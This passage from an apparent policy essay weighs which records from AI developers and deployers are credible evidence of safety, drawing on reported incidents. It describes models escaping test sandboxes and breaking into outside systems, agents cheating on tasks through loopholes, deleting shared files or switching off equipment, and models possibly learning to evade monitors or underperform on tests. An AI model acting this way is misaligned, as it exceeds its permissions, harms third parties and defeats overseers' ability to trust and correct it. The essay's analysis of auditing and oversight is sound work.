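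After the break-in, OpenAI paused two weeks of training on models meant for release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also said that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might have reached the critical level for hacking, and that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Its new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power. These costly steps are better evidence of care than the original pledge, but OpenAI took them after Hugging Face had been harmed.

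### How the companies' explanations changed

A company's first explanation of an accident may also be unreliable, even when it is voluntary. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) described its test environment as "highly isolated" and said that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. It did not mention the observations in May or the alert in June, which appeared in the fuller report five weeks later.

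Anthropic's explanation changed more. In July it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It thought the models had mistaken the internet for part of a simulation. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of that defense. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had recklessly pursued their tasks. It conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

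Anthropic had published milder examples of this behavior, but its tests before release had not shown that the problem was this serious. In a simulation it later built of one type of faulty test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The earlier tests had never combined signs of a real environment with a task that had no permitted solution. A developer can therefore have a long record of real test results and still miss a serious danger.

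Anthropic's count of incidents changed too. Its first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident, from January. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation, so preparing for outside review made the company's records more accurate. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

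### Why the number of disclosed incidents is misleading

A developer that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts will find more incidents than one that never looks. If courts or regulators judged developers only by the number of incidents they disclosed, Anthropic would look worse for having searched thoroughly. Companies that disclosed weak accounting controls had a similar problem.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* found that the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify. The break-in did not kill or injure anyone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI could therefore have complied with the reporting rule without telling the state about the break-in.

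Victims do not reliably report incidents either. Hugging Face detected and stopped its intruder, but the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed nothing. Independent testers caught some other misconduct. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorized actions online, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

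Lawsuits may reveal more. In November, four nonprofits sued in California to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that developers were investigating thousands of cyberattacks and other events in which their models acted without human direction. Its examples include unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It cites news reports for both, but they remain allegations in this case.

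Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that eight other states sued the company in October over claims that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident, and others have asked it to preserve internal documents. Unlike the published framework, such documents could show who saw the early warnings and why the tests continued.

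### One company, very different models

Even a reliable record of a company's general practices may be a poor guide to how a particular model behaves. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks by exploiting a loophole or crossing a boundary instead of doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

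That is nearly an eightfold difference between two models from one developer. Google's company-wide safety framework would be the same evidence in a lawsuit over either model, so it could not help a jury tell them apart. Such frameworks mainly address catastrophic risks, and nobody should expect them to predict everyday cheating, but everyday cheating may be what injures a deployer's neighbors. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was using. The warehouse agent made much the same mistake when it switched off a shared chiller.

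The test's estimates are imprecise because it puts each model through only 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The test therefore cannot reliably distinguish the best models from one another, but a gap between 8% and 63% is too large to dismiss as noise. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

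Automated detection can also undercount cheating. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its figures for cheating as lower bounds, because the AI monitor that reads the transcripts may miss some cases.

A low cheating rate also doesn't mean that a model is safe in other ways. Google's newest models were among the most resistant on Gray Swan's test of malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, four months after other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a nearly impossible hacking test. OpenAI expanded its training against cheating after the incident, which may have fixed much of the problem. Gray Swan's ordinary tasks may also be too different from the hacking test to prompt the same behavior.

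The way a company sets up a model can matter as much as which model it chooses. OpenAI later measured how readily a model would attack computer infrastructure during the hacking test that led to the July incident. Its tendency to do so could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. A court judging the property company would therefore want results for the model its warehouse agent used, with the same instructions, permissions and safeguards.

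### Why company rankings cannot settle the question

Several organizations compare AI developers by what they disclose or promise. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers published in December 2025, gave companies an average score of 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed especially little about how people used their models and what effects this had, which is the information needed to study harm.

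*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three detailed technical reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Each report included useful details that the others lacked. More complete reporting would make a company's tests easier to check, but it would not show that the model was less dangerous.

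The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades nine leading companies on safety in its AI Safety Index. KQED reports that a recent edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds. This is a reason to be careful about relying on frameworks, since a company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. But the index does not measure how much harm each company has caused.

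The relationship between these rankings and the test results can look strong or weak depending on which models are compared. xAI came last on transparency, and its Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of Gray Swan's runs, which fits a link between low transparency and cheating. But Google's two models support opposite conclusions about Google.

Nine companies are also too few to reliably detect a correlation between documentation and harm. The observed correlation would have to be about 0.67 or more to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, which would be large enough to matter, a study of nine companies would have only about a 27% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would require about 29 companies. Testing more models from each company would measure each company's average more precisely, but would not add independent companies.

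### What employers and other deployers disclose

Deployers far outnumber frontier developers, so researchers could in principle compare deployers' records with the harm their systems cause. New York City provides an early test of whether deployers produce these records at all. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. An employer must also post a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

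In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 posted audit reports and 13 posted notices. The law covers only tools that largely replace or substantially assist human judgment, and employers decide whether theirs qualify. An employer without a posted audit might therefore be breaking the law, using an exempt tool or using no tool at all, and an outsider usually can't tell which.

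The city did not look hard for violations. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. As in Gujarat, a second review produced very different results. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

A posted audit is also weaker evidence of fairness than it seems. The auditor must compare how often the tool selects candidates of different sexes and races, but the law sets no pass mark. An employer with poor results has a reason to decide that its tool is exempt, so the posted results may be better than those of employers as a whole. Neither Wright and colleagues nor the Comptroller measured whether employers who complied discriminated less.

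Surveys of deployers often come from companies that sell a remedy. IBM, which sells security and AI governance software, reported in its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* that 13% of the organizations studied had suffered breaches of AI models or applications, and that 97% of those lacked proper access controls on their AI systems. The 97% figure doesn't show that the controls prevent breaches, because every organization in the study had suffered a data breach of some kind. If 97% of organizations without any breach also lacked the controls, there would be no association between lacking them and suffering an AI breach.

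## Which records from frontier developers would carry weight

Nobody has measured how often careful and careless AI developers produce each kind of record, so a court can't look up the likelihood ratios. But it can ask five questions about a record, based on what made records informative in accounting, pollution control and medicine.

- Is it hard for a careless developer to produce? Anyone can copy a policy in an afternoon, but a model with weak safeguards will usually fail a demanding test of them.
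- Did the developer make it before knowing the outcome? A developer that sets its danger threshold after seeing the test score can always choose one that the model stays under.
- Can an outsider check it? Pollution reports in Gujarat became far more reliable under a reform in which engineers repeated some of the auditors' readings.
- Is it complete? A list of passed tests means little without the failures and the total number of tests.
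- Is it costly if false? The deterrent is roughly the penalty times the chance of detection, so a $1 million fine with a 1% chance of detection is worth only $10,000.

The table applies these questions to nine kinds of record. Its ratings are reasoned judgments about a typical example of each, not measurements.

| Record | Hard for a careless developer to produce? | Predates the outcome? | Can outsiders check it? | Complete? | Costly if false? | Likely weight |
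|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | No | Yes | Only that it exists | No | Rarely | Very low |
| Training log | No | Yes | Attendance only | Attendance only | Rarely | Very low |
| General attestation | No | Usually | Hardly | No | If the signer faces a real penalty | Low |
| Conformity with a framework | Slightly | Usually | Partly | Rarely | Rarely | Low |
| Dated risk thresholds with results | Partly | Yes, for the thresholds | Partly | If it includes every result | If the developer must act on the results | Medium |
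| Incident and near-miss reports | Partly | Only for later accidents | Partly | Only with totals | If a regulator investigates | Medium |
| Reproducible evaluation logs | Yes | If the test plan came first | Yes, by rerunning tests | If they include every run | Yes, if someone reruns tests | High |
| Register of findings and fixes | Yes | For accidents after each entry | Yes, by retesting | If it includes every finding | Yes, if someone retests | High |
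| Outside audit | Depends on its depth | Usually | If another auditor can repeat it | Depends on its scope | If auditors can lose their license | Low to high |

An attestation carries more weight when it is specific. An executive's signed statement that "our controls are effective" is hard to disprove, but logs could disprove a statement that the approval step blocked all 200 attempts on June 3.

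Risk thresholds also need to be specific, unlike OpenAI's "critical" level for hacking, which left room for dispute. A more useful threshold would include a number and a consequence, such as suspending hacking tests if a model escapes its isolated environment more than once in 1,000 attempts. The developer would have to set and date the threshold before testing, and publish the result even if the model failed.

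A reproducible evaluation log records the exact model version, its instructions and tools, the active safeguards, the grading method and the output of every run. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors register the questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. An outsider with access to the model can use the log to repeat a random sample of the tests.

One objection is that the tests are immature. A model may have trained on the test questions, or may deliberately perform badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and a test may not measure what its name suggests. Keeping a log doesn't solve these problems, but it lets other people look for them later with better methods. Anthropic found its break-ins by rereading old transcripts, which it could not have done if it had kept only the scores.

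A register of findings and fixes would record each fault, who found it and when, what the developer decided, and whether the repaired system passed a retest. It could show how many of the published findings that received no public response were fixed without an announcement, which Casper and colleagues could not determine. A careless developer could fill its register with trivial faults, but an auditor can test for that by checking whether each known incident and each finding published by outsiders has an entry.

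A good register may also prevent accidents. With a shared register, the OpenAI staff who handled the July outage might have known about the unauthorized channel that colleagues had seen in May. Rewarding developers for keeping registers should divert little effort from hidden safety work, because keeping a convincing register requires that work.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a developer reports that its agent caused no incidents in testing. If the agent's true incident rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no incidents in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

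(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

When *p* is small, this gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n*, or about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 clean trials, the incident rate could still be as high as 1%, and with 30,000 it could be as high as 0.01%. If customers' agents take 10,000 similar actions a day, those rates would mean 100 incidents a day and one a day, respectively. A claim of "no incidents" could describe either record, so it means little unless the developer also gives *n*.

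The same arithmetic can measure how much evidence a clean record provides. Suppose a careful developer's agent causes an incident once in 100,000 trials on average, and a careless developer's agent causes one in every 1,000.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the incident rate | Chance that the careful developer's record is clean | Chance that the careless developer's record is clean | Likelihood ratio |
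|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 99.7% | 74.1% | 1.3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 97.0% | 5.0% | About 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 74.1% | Practically zero | Enormous |

A clean record of 300 trials is only slightly better evidence than the written policy in the earlier example, but 3,000 trials are enough to distinguish these two developers fairly well. About a quarter of careful developers would still have at least one incident in 30,000 trials, so if courts treated any incident as proof of carelessness, careful developers would have a reason to stop testing early.

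The rule of three also depends on how the developer ran the trials. If it ran 30 scenarios ten times each, and the agent behaves almost the same way every time in a given scenario, the 300 runs provide little more evidence than 30 trials, and the upper bound would be close to 10% instead of 1%. The trials must also resemble real use. Anthropic's tests before release did not include the combination of circumstances that led its models to break into real systems.

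Selective reporting can make a clean record nearly worthless. If an agent has an incident rate of 0.5%, a batch of 300 trials has a 22% chance of showing no incidents. A developer that runs five such batches has a 72% chance of getting at least one with no incidents, and it could publish that batch alone. If the developer had registered in advance how many trials it would run, readers could see that the other four batches were missing.

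### Catastrophes and their precursors

A record without catastrophes can't show that the risk of one is acceptably low. To be 95% confident that a developer's risk is below one in 1,000 a year, a regulator would need about 3,000 company-years without a catastrophe, which six developers would take 500 years to accumulate. Models would change many times in that period, and a safe decade with weak models is little evidence that the next year will be safe with stronger ones. No one can get the evidence from deliberate trials either, because a failed trial would be a catastrophe.

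A regulator can instead track precursors, which are more frequent and less harmful events that could lead to a catastrophe. For an AI agent, these might include attempts to leave an isolated environment, controls that fail to block a forbidden action, and alerts that staff see but don't act on. OpenAI had two kinds of precursor before the Hugging Face break-in: the unauthorized channel in May and the alert on June 27.

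Suppose agents try to leave their environment 1,000 times in a million test runs. The isolation fails in 1% of those attempts, and monitoring misses one escape in ten. That gives an average of one undetected escape per million runs. The developer has measured each step without waiting for a disaster.

Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates probably understates the chance of a catastrophe, because it assumes that the failures are independent. One mistake can defeat several safeguards at once. Anthropic's outside tests, for example, had an open internet connection and also lacked the monitoring that covered its internal coding agents. Precursors are therefore more useful for showing which safeguard is weak, and whether it is improving, than for estimating the absolute chance of a catastrophe. They happen often enough for such comparisons. If escape attempts fell from 100 to 50 between two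 equally large sets of runs, the drop would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

A developer can also reduce the number of precursors it reports without becoming safer. It could search fewer transcripts, so it needs to report how many it searched and how. Or it could train its models until the monitor stops raising alerts, which might teach them to behave well or merely to avoid detection. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns more generally that companies optimize for whatever measure the rules reward. It recommends that auditors keep some tests private and that developers promise not to train on them.

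### What existing rules require

California's SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach proposed in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning. Legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets developers, who have much of the expertise, design their own precautions, but requires them to disclose evidence that the government can try to verify and use in later laws.

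SB 53 does fairly well on two of the five questions, because a developer must by law publish its safety framework and follow it. But a framework can set dated thresholds with definite consequences, or it can consist of vague promises, which carry no more weight than a policy. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened the bill before it passed.

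The incident reports are less complete. The Hugging Face break-in fell outside SB 53's reporting duty, even though it was much more than a near miss. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and that the state must strengthen its system for evaluating models. One of their report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, but its recommendations would increase scrutiny of both companies.

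New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. A shorter deadline gives a developer less time to adjust its account to later events, but the first report will often be wrong or incomplete, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's first accounts of their break-ins were. Regulators should keep the early report and require a fuller one later, because the differences between them may be informative. Neither deadline helps much with a developer that never looks for incidents.

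According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the California and New York laws also don't cover risks such as chatbots encouraging self-harm or users becoming emotionally dependent on AI. Records that a developer keeps only to comply with these laws would be of little use in a lawsuit over such harm.

Illinois adds annual outside audits from 2028. These should make it harder for a developer to publish a good framework and ignore it, but a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

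Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must obtain independent evaluations of their models, including after release, if they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, but developers that comply are presumed to conform with the EU AI Act. By January 2026 many developers had signed, though Meta and the Chinese developers had not. The exception for developers that can't find an assessor could matter, because only a few hundred people worldwide appeared to work full time on evaluating the safety of frontier models.

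### How much an audit can detect

An "audit" can mean three weeks of testing or years of continuous access. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels so that readers know how much to rely on a given audit.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Usually weeks, sometimes months | One system from outside, plus some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
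| 2: moderate | Months | Several systems, extensive internal documents and staff in different departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | Any system, decision or relevant employee | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Everything, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

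The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as the next goal for the leading developers. It considers the two highest levels infeasible as of January 2026. At level 1, auditors trust most of what the company tells them. They might report that they found no evidence of a dangerous ability in three weeks of testing. At level 2, they could report that they had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure.

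The paper also argues that auditors should examine the whole company, because a developer has many models and the riskiest may not be the one that customers use. An accurate audit of OpenAI's public products in June 2026 could have missed the model mainly responsible for the July break-in, because OpenAI never meant to release that model. A small change in settings, such as giving an agent a new tool or relaxing a filter, can also make an audit out of date. An audit should therefore list the conditions under which its conclusions hold and expire when those conditions change.

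SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to hire auditors in an accord they signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

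The accord had no dates, but the companies have since agreed to some. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company will form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

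A developer can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and the contract by itself carries about as much weight as a policy. That deadline also falls a month before the companies must have standards to audit against. An auditor that helps write those standards may end up judging its own work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. The criticism is sound, although Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules.

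### Who pays, and who sees the secrets

Auditors have a reason to please the companies they audit if they want to be hired again. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms. That isn't entirely reassuring, because many companies with weak controls received clean reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* would forbid payment by the audited company at level 3 and lists alternatives, including payment by insurers, regulators or an industry levy. It doesn't choose between them because there is little evidence on how well they work.

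California has created some of the institutions it would need for a reform like Gujarat's. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws that set up a framework for independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). If the state assigned auditors from the registry at random, paid them from a levy and had someone repeat a sample of their tests, its system would have the main features of the Gujarat reform.

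Another California bill, the Assure Act, would place outside auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). US regulators already supervise large banks and nuclear plants in a similar way. Auditors inside a company can see how staff respond to an alert, which no document shows reliably. But auditors may find it harder to criticize staff the longer they work alongside them, so the auditors would probably need to rotate.

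Cost is a weak objection to deep audits of the largest developers. Under Hand's formula, a $1 million audit is worth buying if it reduces the chance of a $2 billion disaster by 0.05 percentage points. Cost is a stronger objection for small companies, and requiring deep audits of every company would take more qualified auditors than there are and encourage superficial work. A very low price is also a warning sign, as it was in Gujarat, and $50,000 would not pay for months of work on several systems.

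The need for secrecy is a more serious problem. Full test logs may reveal trade secrets, and a log of biological weapons tests could help someone make a weapon. But outsiders can check a record without it being made public. Auditors can work on the developer's premises, with different people seeing different parts. The board and regulator can receive the full report, while the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute ran a pilot using secure hardware that protected both the tests and the model, though only with small models that were not in commercial use.

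A developer can also prove that it hasn't altered a secret record. When it finishes a test, it runs the log through a standard program that produces a short digital fingerprint, and publishes only the fingerprint. If a court later orders it to produce the log, anyone with access can run the program again and compare the fingerprints. Changing even one character of the log would produce a different fingerprint. A match shows that the log hasn't changed since the fingerprint was published, but not that it was accurate or complete in the first place.

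### Does documentation reduce both risk and cost?

Most routine documentation ranks low in this ordering. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Catastrophic Liability*, arguing that thorough documentation makes frontier AI safer and saves developers money, so companies should want to provide it even if no law requires it.

They conclude from the tug case that voluntary standards such as the NIST framework can already influence a verdict. A developer that documents its precautions can therefore defend itself more easily. Documenting precautions can also force managers to face risks they would otherwise ignore. For example, a company that writes a plan for halting a dangerous project, as NIST suggests, has to decide who can give the order.

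Kierans and colleagues support this with examples from nuclear power, aviation, health care and cybersecurity. Aviation software standards require records that trace a program through its whole life, which lets regulators audit it. For nuclear power, they cite research by Decker and Rauhut with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that documenting good governance can significantly reduce a company's liability and make it easier to get insurance and finance.

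These examples make it plausible that documentation contributes to safety, but they don't show how much. Aviation also has inspectors, licensing and accident investigations, and the case studies don't separate the effect of records from the effects of these other safeguards. Cheaper insurance is evidence of what insurers believe, and if they rely too much on paperwork, documentation could reduce a developer's costs without reducing anyone's risk.

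Their nuclear example also shows how documentation can fail. Before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, critical safety problems persisted in Japan's nuclear industry despite formal compliance procedures. Kierans and colleagues recognize this, and ask developers to record the unexpected abilities they discover, the risks they decide to accept, and their reasons. Such a record is much closer to a register of findings than to a policy, so their argument supports the records given the most weight in the table.

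The claim that a developer without a plan to halt dangerous work would be liable for any resulting damage overstates the law. An injured person would still have to show that such a plan would have prevented the harm, and courts rarely treat failure to follow a standard as enough to prove negligence.

Their proposal to cap the liability of certified developers is also risky. They model it on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the liability of the US nuclear industry, and concede that a cap doesn't limit the danger. A developer that considered only its own losses would ignore any harm above the cap, just as it would ignore harm beyond the value of its assets. A cap would be safe only if the certifier checked that the necessary safeguards existed and worked.

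### Protecting candor without immunity

The most informative records are also the most useful to an injured person's lawyer. A register of findings, for example, shows exactly when a developer learned of a fault. If candid records only make developers more likely to lose lawsuits, developers will keep fewer of them. Companies did this after data breaches, when their lawyers told investigators not to write reports.

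Suppose reporting a near miss would add $2 million to a developer's expected legal costs, and hiding it would carry a 10% chance of being found out. Reporting is cheaper only if the penalty for hiding is more than $20 million. If a legal protection cut the cost of reporting to $500,000, a penalty of just over $5 million would be enough. Finding more of the hidden cases would also reduce the penalty needed, which is a reason to protect and perhaps reward employees who reveal them.

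American law protects candor in several ways that fall well short of immunity. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person can't use a repair made after the accident to prove negligence, though the jury may hear about it for other reasons, such as to show that the repair was feasible if the company denies it. The rule removes one reason to delay a repair. It would do little to protect a register of near misses, because it doesn't cover repairs made before the injury, and many courts don't apply it to the investigation that led to the repair.

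Under aviation law, people who sue over a plane crash can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the probable cause, but they can generally use its investigators' factual reports. The board can therefore speak frankly about what went wrong without deciding who pays, and families can still sue.

Pilots also have a reason to report their own mistakes. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA, the aviation regulator will usually not impose a penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A state could similarly reduce its fines for developers that promptly report near misses. The reduction would not affect a negligence claim by someone the developer had injured.

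Hospitals have a broader protection. A 2005 federal law privileges analyses that they prepare for specialist patient safety organizations, so patients generally can't obtain them for a lawsuit, though they can still get their own medical records. A similar privilege might encourage AI developers to share what they learn from accidents, but it would also give them an incentive to claim it for every embarrassing document.

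For frontier AI, the best compromise is probably to protect a developer's analysis of a failure while letting courts see the facts. Those facts would include test results, system logs, and the dates on which staff learned of a fault, because the weight of the record depends on them. Opinions about why a safeguard failed, and proposals for improving it, could be privileged if the developer shared them with a regulator or an independent safety body. If a developer had no logs where a careful company would have kept them, the court could let the jury hold that against the developer.

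Auditors need some protection too, since a developer might sue over an honest but damaging report. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a limited safe harbor for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices. It also warns against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm, and against giving developers broad protection from liability in exchange for a shallow audit.

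Under such a compromise, the clinic in the warehouse case could obtain a log showing that the agent had tried to switch off the chiller four times before and that an engineer had known for a month, but not the engineer's memo explaining why the approval step kept failing. Withholding the memo might make the clinic's case harder to prove, but without that protection the engineer might not have written it, and the company would have been less likely to repair the fault.
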